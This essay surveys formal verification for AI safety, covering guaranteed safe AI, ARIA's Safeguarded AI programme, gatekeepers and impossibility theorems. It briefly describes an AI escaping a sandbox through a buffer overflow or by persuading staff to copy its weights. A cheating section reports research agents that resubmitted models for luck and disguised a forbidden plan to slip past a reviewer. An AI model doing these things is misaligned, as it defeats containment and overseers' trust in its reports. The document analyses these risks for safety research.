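Memory safety is unusual because its definition doesn't depend on what a program is for, so the same definition works for a video player and a spreadsheet. Other software has almost ready-made specifications. For example, if a programmer rewrites a function to make it faster, the new version should give the same results as the old one. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this idea to translations from Rocq to Lean. A program generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy from the original code, then grades the AI's translation and proof against it.

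Other properties take far more work to state. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs about the machine code of Signal, an encrypted messaging system. One property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, and Lean's kernel checked them. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that nobody has proved correct. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and could draw on definitions of secrecy that cryptographers had already developed.

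Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, divided the work the same way. AI agents built the proofs for parts of liblzma, a widely used decompression library, while people kept control of the specifications. The agents needed 1,595 sessions for one central function alone.

Many ordinary programs have no written specification. For example, an online shop might accept the same discount code twice. This breaks a rule that the owner never wrote down, but the program doesn't crash or access the wrong memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs and explains that they rarely set off automated detectors. The team tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

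Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easy to produce, so the bottleneck is now specifications and models. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Signal project supports their argument, since its AI agents needed human guidance for the specifications and none for the proofs.

"This network is honest" is much harder to specify than any of these. In simplified notation, the claims look like this:

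```lean
-- a software library
theorem no_crash (input : Bytes) (h : input.size < 64 * 2^20) :
    ExitsNormally (run library input)

-- a tiny network
theorem accurate : 0.95 ≤ accuracy network

-- a language model
theorem honest (question : Text) : Honest question (model question)
```

Programmers can define `ExitsNormally` from the rules of the processor and the operating system, and `accuracy` as a count of correct answers, but nobody has a good definition of `Honest`. If it means that every answer is true, a sincere mistake counts as dishonest. If it means that the model says what it believes, somebody has to define what a set of weights believes. The researchers could compare their description of Python with Python itself, but there is no trusted honest model to compare a definition of `Honest` with.

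Networks are also harder to reason about than programs, so a definition would not be enough. Programmers build software from functions with exact conditions. For example, a function that copies n bytes is safe if the destination has room for n bytes. A prover can establish this once and then check that all code calling the function leaves enough room. Because such conditions are exact, a proof can join thousands of these steps without weakening the guarantee. The parts of a trained network have no such conditions, so a proof has to approximate what they do, and each approximation weakens the final guarantee. Even for the toy networks, whose task is clearly defined, the shorter proofs left much of the accuracy unproven.

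### What verified software can do for alignment

Verified software can still protect the computers on which AI systems run. Suppose a developer keeps an AI system in a sandbox and another program reads the files the system produces. If that program has a buffer overflow, the AI system could write a file that takes control of the computer outside the sandbox. A proof that the program is memory-safe rules out this attack. In the debate safety case, ordinary software would have to keep the datacentre isolated and reset it after every run. Servers that store a model's weights need similar protection from thieves.

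The programs that score and check AI research are also good candidates for formal verification. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge found a fault in the program that counted their operations, and Comparator's guarantees depend on its sandbox working. These programs are practical to verify because they are small compared with the AI systems whose work they check.

Developers can also use proofs to check that a model runs as they intended. Engineers write highly optimized programs for AI chips, and a mistake in one could make the deployed model behave differently from the one they tested. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the company SF-Tensor is writing out in Lean the rules of PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips, to prove such programs correct. The specification is nearly ready-made here too, because the fast program should compute the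 same thing as a slow, simple one, apart from small rounding differences.

Proofs can also limit the harm from code that an untrusted AI system writes. If the developer requires a proof of memory safety, the system can't hide a buffer overflow in the code. It could still hide a logic bug that the specification allows, such as a rule that gives one account more access than it should have.

The limits of the October study matter for all these uses. Software for running large models usually uses many threads and loads libraries as it runs, and the theorems cover neither. This software also runs on more complicated hardware than the single processor in the study's model.

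None of these proofs covers a model's aims. The software that runs a network treats its weights as a list of numbers, so a perfectly verified program would run a deceptive network as reliably as an honest one. The deceptive network might also escape without a software bug, by persuading an employee to copy its weights to another computer. Ruling that out would require a mathematical description of people and the world outside the machine, which proposals for guaranteed safe AI call for.

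## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a proof

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system's effects on the world stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, gave the family its name and a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system, because it may later meet situations unlike the tests, or recognize a test and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

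A guarantee has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system's actions;
- a specification, which states what effects are acceptable, for example that a delivery robot has less than a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone on a trip;
- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

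The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out everything else. It should use worst-case assumptions where those effects are uncertain. The proofs about software libraries needed only a model of a processor and an operating system, whereas the robot's model would also need to include streets, weather and pedestrians.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

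| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomized details |
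| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly | Logic, with neural networks to recognize human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
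| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people can rely on the proof-checking program, which may be only a few hundred lines long. A developer can also mix levels within one system, using a precise model of the sensors and a cruder one of how people behave.

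In this framework, a system must be able to satisfy its specification completely. It can meet "Keep the risk below 0.1%" and then stop, but "Make people as healthy as possible" has no upper limit, so the system could always push further.

### How an untrusted system gets permission to act

The system that makes the plans can be a black box that nobody trusts. In outline, the arrangement works like this:

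1. People settle the specification, ideally through public deliberation, and experts audit the world model.
2. The AI system proposes a plan, together with a certificate that the plan meets the specification.
3. A small trusted program, the gatekeeper, checks the certificate. If the check fails, the plan doesn't run.
4. While the plan runs, a monitor compares events with the world model's predictions. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over.

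The backup is necessary because switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car on a motorway. Permission can also expire. If the system needs a new certificate every hour, each one only has to cover an hour of behaviour, which is easier to prove safe than an unlimited period.

### A certificate for a boat

Suppose an AI system must steer a survey boat away from a rock 11 metres off. The specification requires the chance of ever hitting the rock to be at most 0.1%. In the world model, each second under the proposed steering plan, the boat either moves a metre farther away, with probability 2/3, or is pushed a metre closer by a wave, with probability 1/3. If the boat hits the rock, it stays there.

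The AI system submits its plan with a function B that gives each state a number. For a boat d metres from the rock, B(d) = 1/2ᵈ. The checker confirms three facts:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The only unsafe state is d = 0, and B(0) = 1.
- B never rises in expectation. From distance d, its average value a second later is (2/3) × 1/2ᵈ⁺¹ + (1/3) × 1/2ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/3 + 2/3) × 1/2ᵈ, which is exactly B(d).

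If a function B has these properties, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. Here that value is 1/2¹¹ = 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, so the plan meets the specification.

To prove this, let pₙ(s) be the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from state s. With no steps, this is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so it is at most B(s). Suppose pₙ is at most B in every state. From a safe state s, pₙ₊₁(s) is the average of pₙ over the possible next states. That is at most the average of B over those states, which is at most B(s). The bound therefore holds for every n, and so for the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

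In Lean, the theorem could look like this:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def hitWithin {S : Type*} (next : S → PMF S)
    (bad : Set S) : ℕ → S → ENNReal
  | 0, s => if s ∈ bad then 1 else 0
  | n + 1, s => if s ∈ bad then 1 else
      ∑' t, next s t * hitWithin next bad n t

theorem certificate_bound {S : Type*} (next : S → PMF S)
    (bad : Set S) (B : S → ENNReal)
    (high : ∀ s ∈ bad, 1 ≤ B s)
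    (noRise : ∀ s, ∑' t, next s t * B t ≤ B s) :
    ∀ n s, hitWithin next bad n s ≤ B s := by
  sorry
```

The world model is `next`, which gives the probabilities of the next state. The type `ENNReal` contains no negative numbers. A person or an AI system needs to prove this theorem only once. After that, each new plan requires proofs of just `high` and `noRise`.

The certificate covers all future time, whereas simulations could follow the boat for only a limited time. Checking B also takes only a few lines, even though finding it may be very hard. For a neural network that controls a power grid, nobody could write B by hand. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes having AI train certificates for such systems and keeping the checker small. The checker still has to confirm the conditions over whole regions of states, since a sample of points could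 miss the place where B rises.

Many systems can't meet the third condition forever. A boat that has to stay near the rock, for example, will eventually meet an unlucky series of waves. If B can rise by at most c per step on average, the same proof shows that the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most the starting value of B plus c × n. With a starting value of 0.0005 and c = 0.0000001, this limit is 0.00086 for an hour of one-second steps but about 0.009 for a day, which is a practical reason for permission to expire.

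### When the world model is wrong

The certificate says nothing about a sea that differs from the model. Suppose the modeller overlooked a current, so that the boat moves away from the rock less often than two times in three. The certificate would still pass every check and promise 0.05%, while the true risk would be this:

| True chance of moving away each second | Chance of ever hitting the rock |
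|---|---|
| 66.7%, as in the model | 0.05% |
| 60% | 1.2% |
| 55% | 11% |
| 50% or less | 100% |

A more cautious model would use a range instead of a single number. For example, the chance of moving away might be anything from 60% up each second, and it could change from one second to the next. Then B(d) = (2/3)ᵈ is a valid certificate for every sea in that range. It gives a limit of 1.2%, so the gatekeeper would now reject the plan, and the boat would have to start at least 18 metres from the rock to meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include this sort of uncertainty, which they call Knightian, where the modeller knows what might happen but can't put a probability on it.

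The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the model as a whole. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, the model holds for an hour of one-second steps with probability 99.64%. The remaining 0.36% chance of model error is about seven times the risk that the boat's certificate allows, so it is enough on its own to break the specification.

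Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, and the model's past accuracy may be a poor guide because a planner searches many plans for one that the model scores well. If the model is accurate for 99 routes but misses the current on another, that route may look like the fastest safe one, so the planner will tend to choose it. An untrusted system might look for such errors on purpose.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

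The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has tried to turn the proposal into working tools. Its programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple led it at first. The original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

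The plan has since changed a great deal:

| Part of the 2024 plan | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Tools: languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates | ARIA expanded it to cover software, hardware and scientific models |
| Machine learning: £18 million for a non-profit to develop the AI that would use the tools | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to tools |
| Applications: energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | ARIA redirected it, starting with cybersecurity |

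Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for. By then, he was also more likely than not to reject every applicant.

ARIA changed the applications later, for a different reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. An earlier version of its web page, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that this plan relied on the hope that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that progress had proved this hope wrong. ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and let the existing projects finish.

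On 30 April, ARIA (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years. He stayed on as an adviser. In the new plan, published in May, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by using AI to write secure software with proofs.

An earlier project by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, is a good precedent for this. Its verified software held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The demonstration Dalrymple favoured in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often connect over the internet.

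Part of the tools budget pays for mathematics. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project by Mirco Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates, which are functions like B that never rise in expectation. Vanessa Kosoy's project on the theory of learning agents has closed. Ammann also wants a common language that lets engineers combine models of software, physical processes and neural networks, and compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which led to modern databases.

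Results from physical applications are modest so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modeled the processes mathematically, and picked out promising uses. As of early December 2026, ARIA does not seem to have published a case of an AI system running part of such an industry under the kind of guarantee the 2024 paper describes. At that time, it was accepting proposals for verified security software, to be developed in eight-week cycles with a separate team attacking each result, and had not yet announced the winners of its previous call.

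The programme has therefore moved towards problems whose specifications are easiest to write. A firewall's world model mostly contains computers and attackers' messages, and engineers can say exactly which messages the firewall must block. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, but the hardest part of the original proposal, a trustworthy model of the world outside the computer, remains largely untested.

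### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics such as Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubt that formal proofs can establish much about the physical world. The difficulty of a proof varies greatly between tasks, even for a single machine such as a DNA synthesizer, which makes genetic material to order. Proving that the synthesizer refuses every sequence on a fixed list requires a model of the machine but not of disease. A customer could still order a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Proving that it refuses every sequence that could help someone make a pathogen requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both proofs, and describe machines that can't make certain pathogens as one of the easier early goals.

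Even perfect laws of physics wouldn't be enough to build the missing model, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on details of human cells that somebody has to measure. Some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but then a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same knowledge could help someone make it more dangerous. A world model from the time of the work could have covered that pathogen only by treating a large part of biology as potentially dangerous.

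Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works when the modeller knows what is uncertain. The boat's range of 60% to 100% protects against a weak current but not a strong one, and the mathematics does not determine how wide the range should be.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. This requires predicting the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the system's own model might be an unreadable network that people could not audit. A guarantee also needs a broader model than an attack does, because it must rule out every weakness and an attacker needs only one.

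Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then inspect and challenge them, as regulators do with nuclear plants. This is a good argument for writing world models even if the final number is unreliable, but it is a weaker defence of the guarantee itself, because a figure like 0.0005 can give people more confidence than the assumptions deserve.

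People are the hardest thing to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an advanced AI system, and probably just as hard to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what each person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. That can work for a robot that must avoid pedestrians, because people can move only so fast, but it works badly for a system that gives advice. If the boat has a human captain, and the model allows the captain to steer anywhere after hearing the advice, then no advice is provably safe. If the model assumes that the captain always follows good advice, the proof depends on an assumption that is sometimes false.

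Specifications are similarly difficult to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer has to define harm and predict what people will do with each answer. The developer could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but would then again face the problem of defining what a network believes. A measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable system searches for plans that satisfy it.

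Safety can be easier to define for a whole machine than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but an engineer can define a collision between a car and a person. The specification should also require some useful behaviour, since a car that never moves would avoid causing collisions. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) therefore specifies that the system must be able to do everything on a list of required behaviours and must do nothing outside a larger set of permitted ones.

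Gopinath also proves in Lean that a whole system meets its specification if each component meets its own obligations and the rules that connect the components are sound. Such a theorem would let engineers verify a large system piece by piece. They would still have to prove that the real software and its effects outside the computer match the model in the theorem.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

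Some recent papers go further and argue that guaranteed safety is mathematically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on three older results:

- **Rice's theorem (1953).** Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Safety, in the sense of a limit on a program's outputs, is such a property.
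- **Gödel's incompleteness theorem (1931).** Any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Some safe programs therefore have no safety proof from those axioms.
- **Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950).** No program can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Limiting AI systems to finite machines therefore doesn't help if one procedure must handle machines of all sizes.

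All three are about covering every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a particular finite system can be verified at one moment, though this may take impossibly long. Großmann cites similar results to argue that no general method can certify alignment in open-ended use, but adds that they describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

Self-modification seems to make matters worse. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can decide, for every system now certified safe, whether it will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. He adds that a supervisor can't solve the problem, because any AI able to audit a general AI would itself be general and need its own supervisor.

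These conclusions don't apply to a gatekeeper that checks proofs. Suppose an AI system can rewrite itself but can act only through a fixed gatekeeper, which runs on a computer the system can't alter. If the gatekeeper lets through only plans with valid certificates, it will keep doing so however often the system changes. The gatekeeper doesn't have to be as intelligent as the system, because it only has to check the certificates that the system finds.

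Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a theorem related to Gödel's to argue that any set of guardrails on a chatbot will let some harmful prompts through. The proof doesn't support this. It shows only that there is a true statement the guardrail can't verify, and that statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a certain prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocks every prompt lets no harmful ones through, even though it can't verify such statements either.

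The most careful of these papers is Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026). It describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. A program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls "opening the safe". The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

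**Theorem.** No such rulebook approves every safe program and no unsafe one.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program M and write a new program: "Run M. If M ever stops, open the safe."
2. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever.
3. A perfect rulebook would therefore contain evidence, for every M that runs forever, that it does so.
4. By running M and searching for this evidence at the same time, one could always find out whether M stops. That is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve.

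However, a rulebook can in principle list exactly the unsafe programs, because if a program opens the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this happen. For two harder rules, "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", no rulebook can list exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve: "Search for evidence that this rulebook approves me. If you find it, open the safe." A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, because the approval would make it unsafe. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program needs little code beyond the rulebook's own checking program. In experiments with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, it needed fewer than 950 extra characters each time.

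If programs can run for at most T steps, the question becomes decidable, because a gatekeeper can run each program for T steps and observe what it does. But any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some program, since a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A gatekeeper can often run ordinary software in a sandbox, but it can't test a plan to change a power grid this way, because running the plan would change the grid.

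### Running only what comes with a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues don't need a procedure that judges every program. Their gatekeeper refuses anything that arrives without a valid certificate, including programs that happen to be safe. Pérez-Acle's last theorem shows exactly what this achieves. Let P be the set of safe programs, A the set that the gatekeeper admits, and O the set that it must admit because people need them. The gatekeeper does its job if

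O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The checker ensures that A lies within P, so it accepts no unsafe program. Whether O lies within A depends on whether somebody can find a proof for each program that people need. The impossibility theorem rules out success only if O has to include every safe program. Pérez-Acle lists proof-carrying code, in which each program arrives with a proof, among the methods that fit the theorem. The Linux kernel similarly has a verifier that admits certain small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. If a safe extension fails the check, the programmer can rewrite it.

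So the answer does meet the November theorem, but only by rejecting some safe programs. The loss can be small when the requirement is simple. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Methods that never approve an unsafe program certified 98.2% of these as either safe or unsafe. When the requirement was to keep a secret, the methods reached a verdict on only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. Cruder rules reject a larger share of safe systems as systems grow. Among all possible systems with three internal states, a rule that admits only those with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe ones, compared with 47.3% for systems with five states. These systems are tiny, so the results don't show how much would be lost with useful AI.

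The programs in the proof of the theorem are odd, and most would be no loss in practice. If a developer's otherwise useful software had a line that opens the safe under some obscure mathematical condition, the developer could delete that line. Better provers also enlarge A. Before 20 November 2026, nobody could have certified a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis now lets anyone show that this program will never open the safe.

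Self-modifying systems can follow the same rule. A new version must have a proof before it replaces the old one, and if the system can't find a proof, the old version keeps running. The system may improve more slowly than one without the rule, or stop improving.

The theorem also assumes that opening the safe is a single operation that anyone can recognize, and Pérez-Acle says it is not a model of harm. For a plan that acts on people or ecosystems, the gatekeeper would first need a specification and a world model, and an error in either could let a harmful plan into A. The impossibility theorems don't address this problem, and the rule about proofs doesn't solve it.

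If applied strictly today, the rule would permit much ordinary software and some industrial controllers, but it would block chatbots that talk freely with the public, because nobody can prove what people will do with the answers. Companies that ignored the rule could therefore offer far more than those that followed it. ARIA's original plan depended on wide agreement to use gatekeepers, and Ammann no longer expects that agreement in time.

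## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A gatekeeper can check a certificate mechanically, but people have to supply the world model and the specification. The other efforts also leave work to people, though the kind of work varies.

| Case | Statement | Checker | Author of the statement | Result so far | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Conjectures | 1,642 open mathematical problems | Lean's kernel | Volunteers and Google DeepMind staff, now mostly with AI tools | Several problems solved, including nine of Erdős's | Whether the Lean matches the original problem |
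| Safety theory in Lean | A limit on a quantilizer's expected cost; the existence of deterministic natural latents | Lean's kernel and Comparator | Alignment researchers and forum readers | AI replaced a broken proof about natural latents | Whether the definitions fit real AI systems |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Short advice can explain why a circuit has no hits | Tests of a proposed verifier, since a proof may not exist | ARC | No proof or disproof | Whether neural networks resemble these circuits |
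| Matching sampling | An estimator can equal sampling without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones | Written proofs and a contest grader | ARC | A large saving in time on wide random networks | What counts as "mechanistic" |
| Debate | An honest debater wins under certain conditions | Lean's kernel for the 2023 theorem, readers for later ones | Theorists, several at Google DeepMind | One theorem in Lean, and a later one corrected in 2026 | Whether the judges are right and training finds good strategies |
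| Networks and software | A minimum accuracy; no crash on any input under 64 megabytes | A bounding program for networks, Rocq for software | Researchers; existing fuzz tests | 151 tiny networks and 123 libraries | Whether the property is the one that matters |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A plan keeps risk below a limit in a world model | A certificate checker | Experts, with public deliberation | Tools and mathematics, but apparently no industrial system | Whether the model and the limit are right |

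Lean's kernel is the checker in three of the seven rows, and for debate it has checked only the older theorem. Every row has an entry in the last column, and most of those entries are about whether a definition fits what it is meant to describe.

### Where the alignment question goes

Most of the theorems have the form "if these conditions hold, the system behaves well", and the hard question for alignment is whether the conditions hold. A quantilizer's expected cost is low if the base distribution is safe. An honest debater wins if the judges are reliable and the argument is stable. Dalrymple and colleagues include the condition in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, which requires the system to satisfy its specification with respect to a world model.

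Some of the cases don't fit this pattern. The accuracy bounds for tiny networks have no doubtful conditions, because the weights are known and the list of inputs is complete. ARC's conjecture isn't conditional either, since it states that a certain verifier exists. It doesn't mention alignment, so ARC has to argue separately that trained networks have explanations of the same kind. The difficulty with the matching sampling principle is that it uses a word nobody has defined. The alignment question can therefore be in a theorem's assumptions, in its definitions, or in an informal argument, outside the Lean file, about why the theorem matters.

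The conditions also differ in what happens when they are false. An unstable argument in a debate, or a misunderstanding of a tiny network, only reduces usefulness. A current missing from the boat's world model, or a bias that all the judges share, produces false confidence. The consequences of a false condition matter more than the number of conditions a theorem has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this difference into account when they designed their protocol, which requires stability "only for usefulness, not safety".

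Some conditions appear nowhere in the theorem. The developers of Lean (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI system converted the zlib compression library to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In simplified notation:

```lean
theorem zlib_roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (maxSize : Nat) (hsize : data.size ≤ maxSize) :
    decompress (compress data level) maxSize = .ok data
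```

The assumption `hsize` is harmless and easy to see. But the theorem covers only files that this compressor produced, so it doesn't apply to a malicious file from elsewhere. It also assumes that the runtime, the supporting code every compiled Lean program needs, is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that 105 million test runs of the program found no memory errors in the verified application's own code, but exposed two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one of them a buffer overflow in the runtime.

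### How many attempts a good statement takes

Researchers seldom got an important statement right the first time, and they discovered their mistakes in different ways.

| Statement | Problem | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's first conjecture about circuits | A verifier could succeed by running the circuit on a few random inputs | ARC looked for easy ways to satisfy it |
| The 2018 debate theorem | It assumed debaters with unlimited computing power | Experiments with human debaters exposed obfuscated arguments |
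| The 2025 definition of stability | It limited conditional probabilities instead of overall ones | Three other theorists found the error |
| Natural latents for many variables | The condition was too weak | The contributor noticed it after Lean had accepted the proof |
| Erdős Problem 978 | It lacked several conditions | Contributors tried to write it in Lean |

A strong prover could have found some of these quickly. If a researcher had asked it to prove ARC's first conjecture, it might have returned the program that runs the circuit a hundred times.

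The 2018 debate theorem is true, so a prover would not have revealed that one of its assumptions is unrealistic. Replacing that assumption took two further protocols, which shows that writing the statement for a concept this new is clearly research.

Statements about crashes, or about picking the largest of four numbers, needed much less work because people had agreed on what counts as a failure long before anyone tried to prove anything. Alignment researchers have not agreed on what counts as honesty or deception.

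### Cheating and trivial success

In a scored task, a contestant can benefit from anything that raises the number. The White-Box Estimation Challenge had trouble with the program that counted its contestants' operations, and AI agents doing alignment research have also looked for shortcuts. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that invented training methods and received scores on safety benchmarks. A monitor and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts:

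- In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model and hoped for a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format.
- In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

The numbers add up to more than 39 because some attempts involved more than one kind. Only resubmission worked, and it put one method in the top three of its leaderboard. None of the cheating methods became a reported result.

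Resubmitting the same method can raise its best score because scores contain random error. Suppose a method's true score is 60% and the error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten identical submissions will then score about 64.6% on average. Resubmitting a proof doesn't help, because a kernel gives the same result on the same file every time.

People and AI systems can still cheat with proofs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in Lean that made a very short false proof appear to have been checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A solver can also change the code around a theorem so that its text means something else, so the *Formal Conjectures* maintainers use Comparator and similar tools and inspect solutions by hand.

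Faults in Lean's kernel are easier to repair than faults in a score, because all Lean targets share the kernel and one fix protects them all. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, uses Lean partly for this reason. Benchmarks without formal proofs often need separate checking code for each problem, and each program can have its own bugs.

Proofs have a different weakness in that the statement proved may be true for an uninteresting reason. In a footnote, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that its own conjecture could turn out to be true for a reason that explains little, and considers this likelier than its turning out to be false for such a reason. A verifier might meet both conditions using advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure. A proof based on such a verifier would settle the conjecture without helping ARC explain anything.

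It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a success was trivial, because Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof even if the formal statement is weaker than intended. Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, solved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes this as a trivial proof of a weaker problem than Erdős intended. According to the *Formal Conjectures* paper, the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it. Both accounts could be right, because a statement can have an unnecessary hypothesis and also be weaker than intended.

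Scores and proofs both allow trivial success. For example, a model that refuses every request will get a perfect score on a test of whether it helps with harmful ones. But a model can also score well by luck, or by cheating, since scores depend on more software that somebody could exploit.

### The case for formalizing almost everything

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives an unusually optimistic view of how far formal methods could go. The essay began with a discussion in Miranda's research group about AI coding assistants, which produce text faster than people can read it. A colleague worried that people would skim the text and trust it. Miranda's answer is that people shouldn't have to read all of it. The argument has three premises:

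1. A program such as Lean's kernel can check a proof, so a person only has to check that the statement means what they intended.
2. Checking a statement is far cheaper than checking a proof.
3. Most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically.

If all three are true, much of the work of overseeing AI is asking the right question. Miranda includes love, feelings, values and relationships in the third premise. Miranda doesn't think a Lean file could replace a relationship, but claims that the structure of these things can in principle be written in a rich enough formal language, and that probability theory can accommodate more than people assume.

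The first premise holds, apart from bugs, in every case where someone has written a full proof in Lean. Whether the second holds depends on the subject. It clearly holds for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the Signal project's specifications are so long that they are hard to read, and the quantilizer case saves the reader almost no work.

The third premise is about what is possible in principle, but a target is useful only if it exists in practice. Suppose someone defines love as a lasting tendency to choose actions that benefit another person, even when that requires sacrifice. This definition is easy to write using probabilities and utilities. But a conscientious nurse who feels nothing special for a patient might satisfy it, and a parent who loves a child but keeps making selfish choices might not. Most people would see that the definition is wrong but couldn't supply the right one. Even if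 a perfect definition exists, somebody has to find it and other people have to recognize it.

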